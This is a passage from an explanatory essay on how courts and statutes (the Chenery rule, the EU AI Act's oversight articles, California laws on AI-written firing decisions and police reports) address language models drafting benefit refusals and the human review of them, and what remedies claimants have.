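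Federal courts apply the same rule to refusals of Social Security disability benefits. If the rule covered the woman's claim and her refusal letter said only that she had a telephone and did not call, the agency's lawyers could not defend the refusal in court by adding that the hospital had a telephone too. The rule would apply whether a lawyer or a language model had thought of the new reason.

The *Chenery* rule depends on when the agency adopted a reason, not on whether the reason led to the outcome. If a model generated the refusal letter after an officer had clicked "refuse", any reasons in the letter when it went out would still count as the agency's original grounds, even though psychologists would call them after-the-fact reasons.

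Someone who wins in court may also gain little. After the 1943 ruling, the commission reconsidered and reached the same result, this time basing it on its own experience, and the Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Courts that find a fault in an agency's reasons usually send the case back to the agency. Reconsidering takes work, which gives the agency an incentive to reason properly the first time. A language model reduces that work, so the claimant may have to win several times before anyone reconsiders her father's fall.

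*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) deals with reasons that an agency gives when it makes a decision but does not hold. In 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the next census would ask about citizenship, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found that the evidence before Ross was enough to support his choice, but it held by five votes to four that his stated reason seemed contrived, and sent the matter back.

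The Court stressed that this was unusual. Officials may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and courts do not normally ask what was in their minds. That reluctance goes back to *United States v. Morgan* (1941), in which the Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the agriculture secretary about how he had studied a file. To persuade a court to inquire, a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith. The challengers in the census case had thousands of pages of internal documents, and the humanities grantees likewise relied on emails and spreadsheets.

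A generated rationale is easiest to attack as contrived when an official wanted a result for one reason and asked a model to write up another. When an overworked officer approves a letter unread, no hidden motive contradicts the reasons in it. The better argument against the agency is then a 1936 ruling, earlier in the same *Morgan* litigation, that whoever decides must consider the evidence. Assistants may sift and summarise the evidence, and an agency could say that its model is such an assistant. A claimant would have to show that the officer considered nothing at all. An office software log might help her, since it could show that the officer had the file open for only four seconds, without anyone questioning the officer about their thoughts. A court might still presume that the officer had done the job properly.

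### What a reviewer would have to do

These courts ruled after a decision had already hurt someone, whereas some newer statutes regulate human review in advance. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits.

Article 14 of the act requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

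Complying in substance would require the officer in the benefit office to know, for instance, that the model often overlooks telephone notes, and to be able to reject its proposal without a manager's permission. But both articles mostly concern what the officer can do. An agency could train its officers, give them a "reject" button and keep a record of both, then claim to have met the letter of Article 14 even if the officers approved everything. A regulator might answer that allowing two minutes per file does not provide the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

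Of these requirements, authority matters most for keeping the officer from becoming a moral crumple zone. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a therapy service in which several language models advise patients and one human therapist takes over when a model's reply matches a list of warning signs. The therapist is responsible when something goes wrong but sees only what the list catches. Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue that a human in the loop is useful only if that person can intervene meaningfully in the decision.

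The AI Act also treats the four parts a model could play in the woman's refusal differently. A system that recommends refusing a claim, or closes it automatically, plainly assesses whether she qualifies. But the act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment or improve work a person has finished. An agency could argue that a model which only sorts files or drafts letters is exempt, even though sorting can settle the outcome. The exemptions do not apply if the system profiles people.

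None of these duties applies to benefit systems yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used for benefits, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) links the delay to the need to have technical standards and other support in place first.

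California has taken a narrower approach. In September 2026 it banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. The ban raises the same difficulty as "solely" in Article 22, because a manager who clicks "approve" has taken some part in the decision. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, addressed this more directly. When an employer relied mainly on a system's output, the bill would have required a human reviewer to examine that output and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews or witness interviews. Under the new ban, a manager could follow the same procedure to show that they made the decision. If the software recommends firing a driver for late deliveries, the manager would ask the driver about them, check whether the depot had loaded the van late, and write down a conclusion.

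The other California law, passed in 2025, governs police reports that officers write with AI. Each report must include a notice that AI wrote some or all of it and must name the program. The officer must sign a statement that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings the program drew on.

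An officer who signed without reading would be making a false statement, and others could use the saved draft to find out. If the final report repeats a phrase from the draft that the video contradicts, a defence lawyer can ask the officer why they let it stand. The law does not measure how carefully the officer read, and a draft may be unchanged because it was accurate. But the law produces evidence about individual reports, which Article 14 does not do directly. The benefit agency could do the same by keeping the model's proposal, the first draft of each letter and the officer's changes.

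### Who finds out, who can sue and how long it takes

A claimant cannot use most of these rules unless she knows or suspects that a model was involved. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions under Article 22. But an agency that believes the article does not apply because its officers click to approve decisions will not send that notice, so the claimant never learns that she could challenge that belief. Article 26(11) of the AI Act is better on this point because it requires organisations to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, even if an officer approves those decisions. That provision also does not apply until its new date, which was part of the deal EU negotiators reached in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

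Disclosure rules also miss people who use a chatbot on their own initiative. An officer might paste a file into a public chatbot to save time without the agency knowing. Percy and d'Avila Garcez point out that EU rules on declaring AI apply to those who develop tools, not to people who use AI informally at work. The intern and the law clerk behind the two withdrawn American court orders did something similar.

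Even a claimant who knows about the model may have no one to sue. *Chenery* applies to federal agencies, and American landlords and insurers often owe the people they turn down much less of an explanation, or none. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator and gives them a right to an explanation for some high-risk decisions, but it does not itself provide compensation. Regulators can also reject complaints, as the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse did with OQ's complaint against SCHUFA after considering it for 20 months.

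Small sums also discourage lawsuits. Moffatt received C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was compensation and the rest interest and fees. The tribunal was a practical place to claim it because, according to the law firm Lerners, it is designed for disputes of up to C$5,000, and Moffatt needed no lawyer. If only one misled customer in 50 made a claim, a similar error would cost an airline about C$13 in compensation per misled customer, which might be less than the cost of checking the chatbot. A ruling like *Moffatt* establishes who is responsible, but it changes the company's behaviour only if enough people bring claims or enough newspapers report them.

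Moffatt waited 15 months from booking the first flight to the tribunal's decision. OQ complained in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The CJEU then sent her case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. The census challengers did better because delay helped them. The forms had to go to the printer, so within days of the Supreme Court's ruling in late June 2019, the government dropped the question instead of preparing a new reason for it.

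Delay usually favours the agency. A tribunal can order it to pay the woman what it owes her, but by then she may have fallen behind on her rent. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing before an agency stops their payments. Six years later, the Court held that an agency could stop disability benefits before a hearing, as long as one followed. Neither ruling required an agency to pay a new claimant while she contests a refusal.
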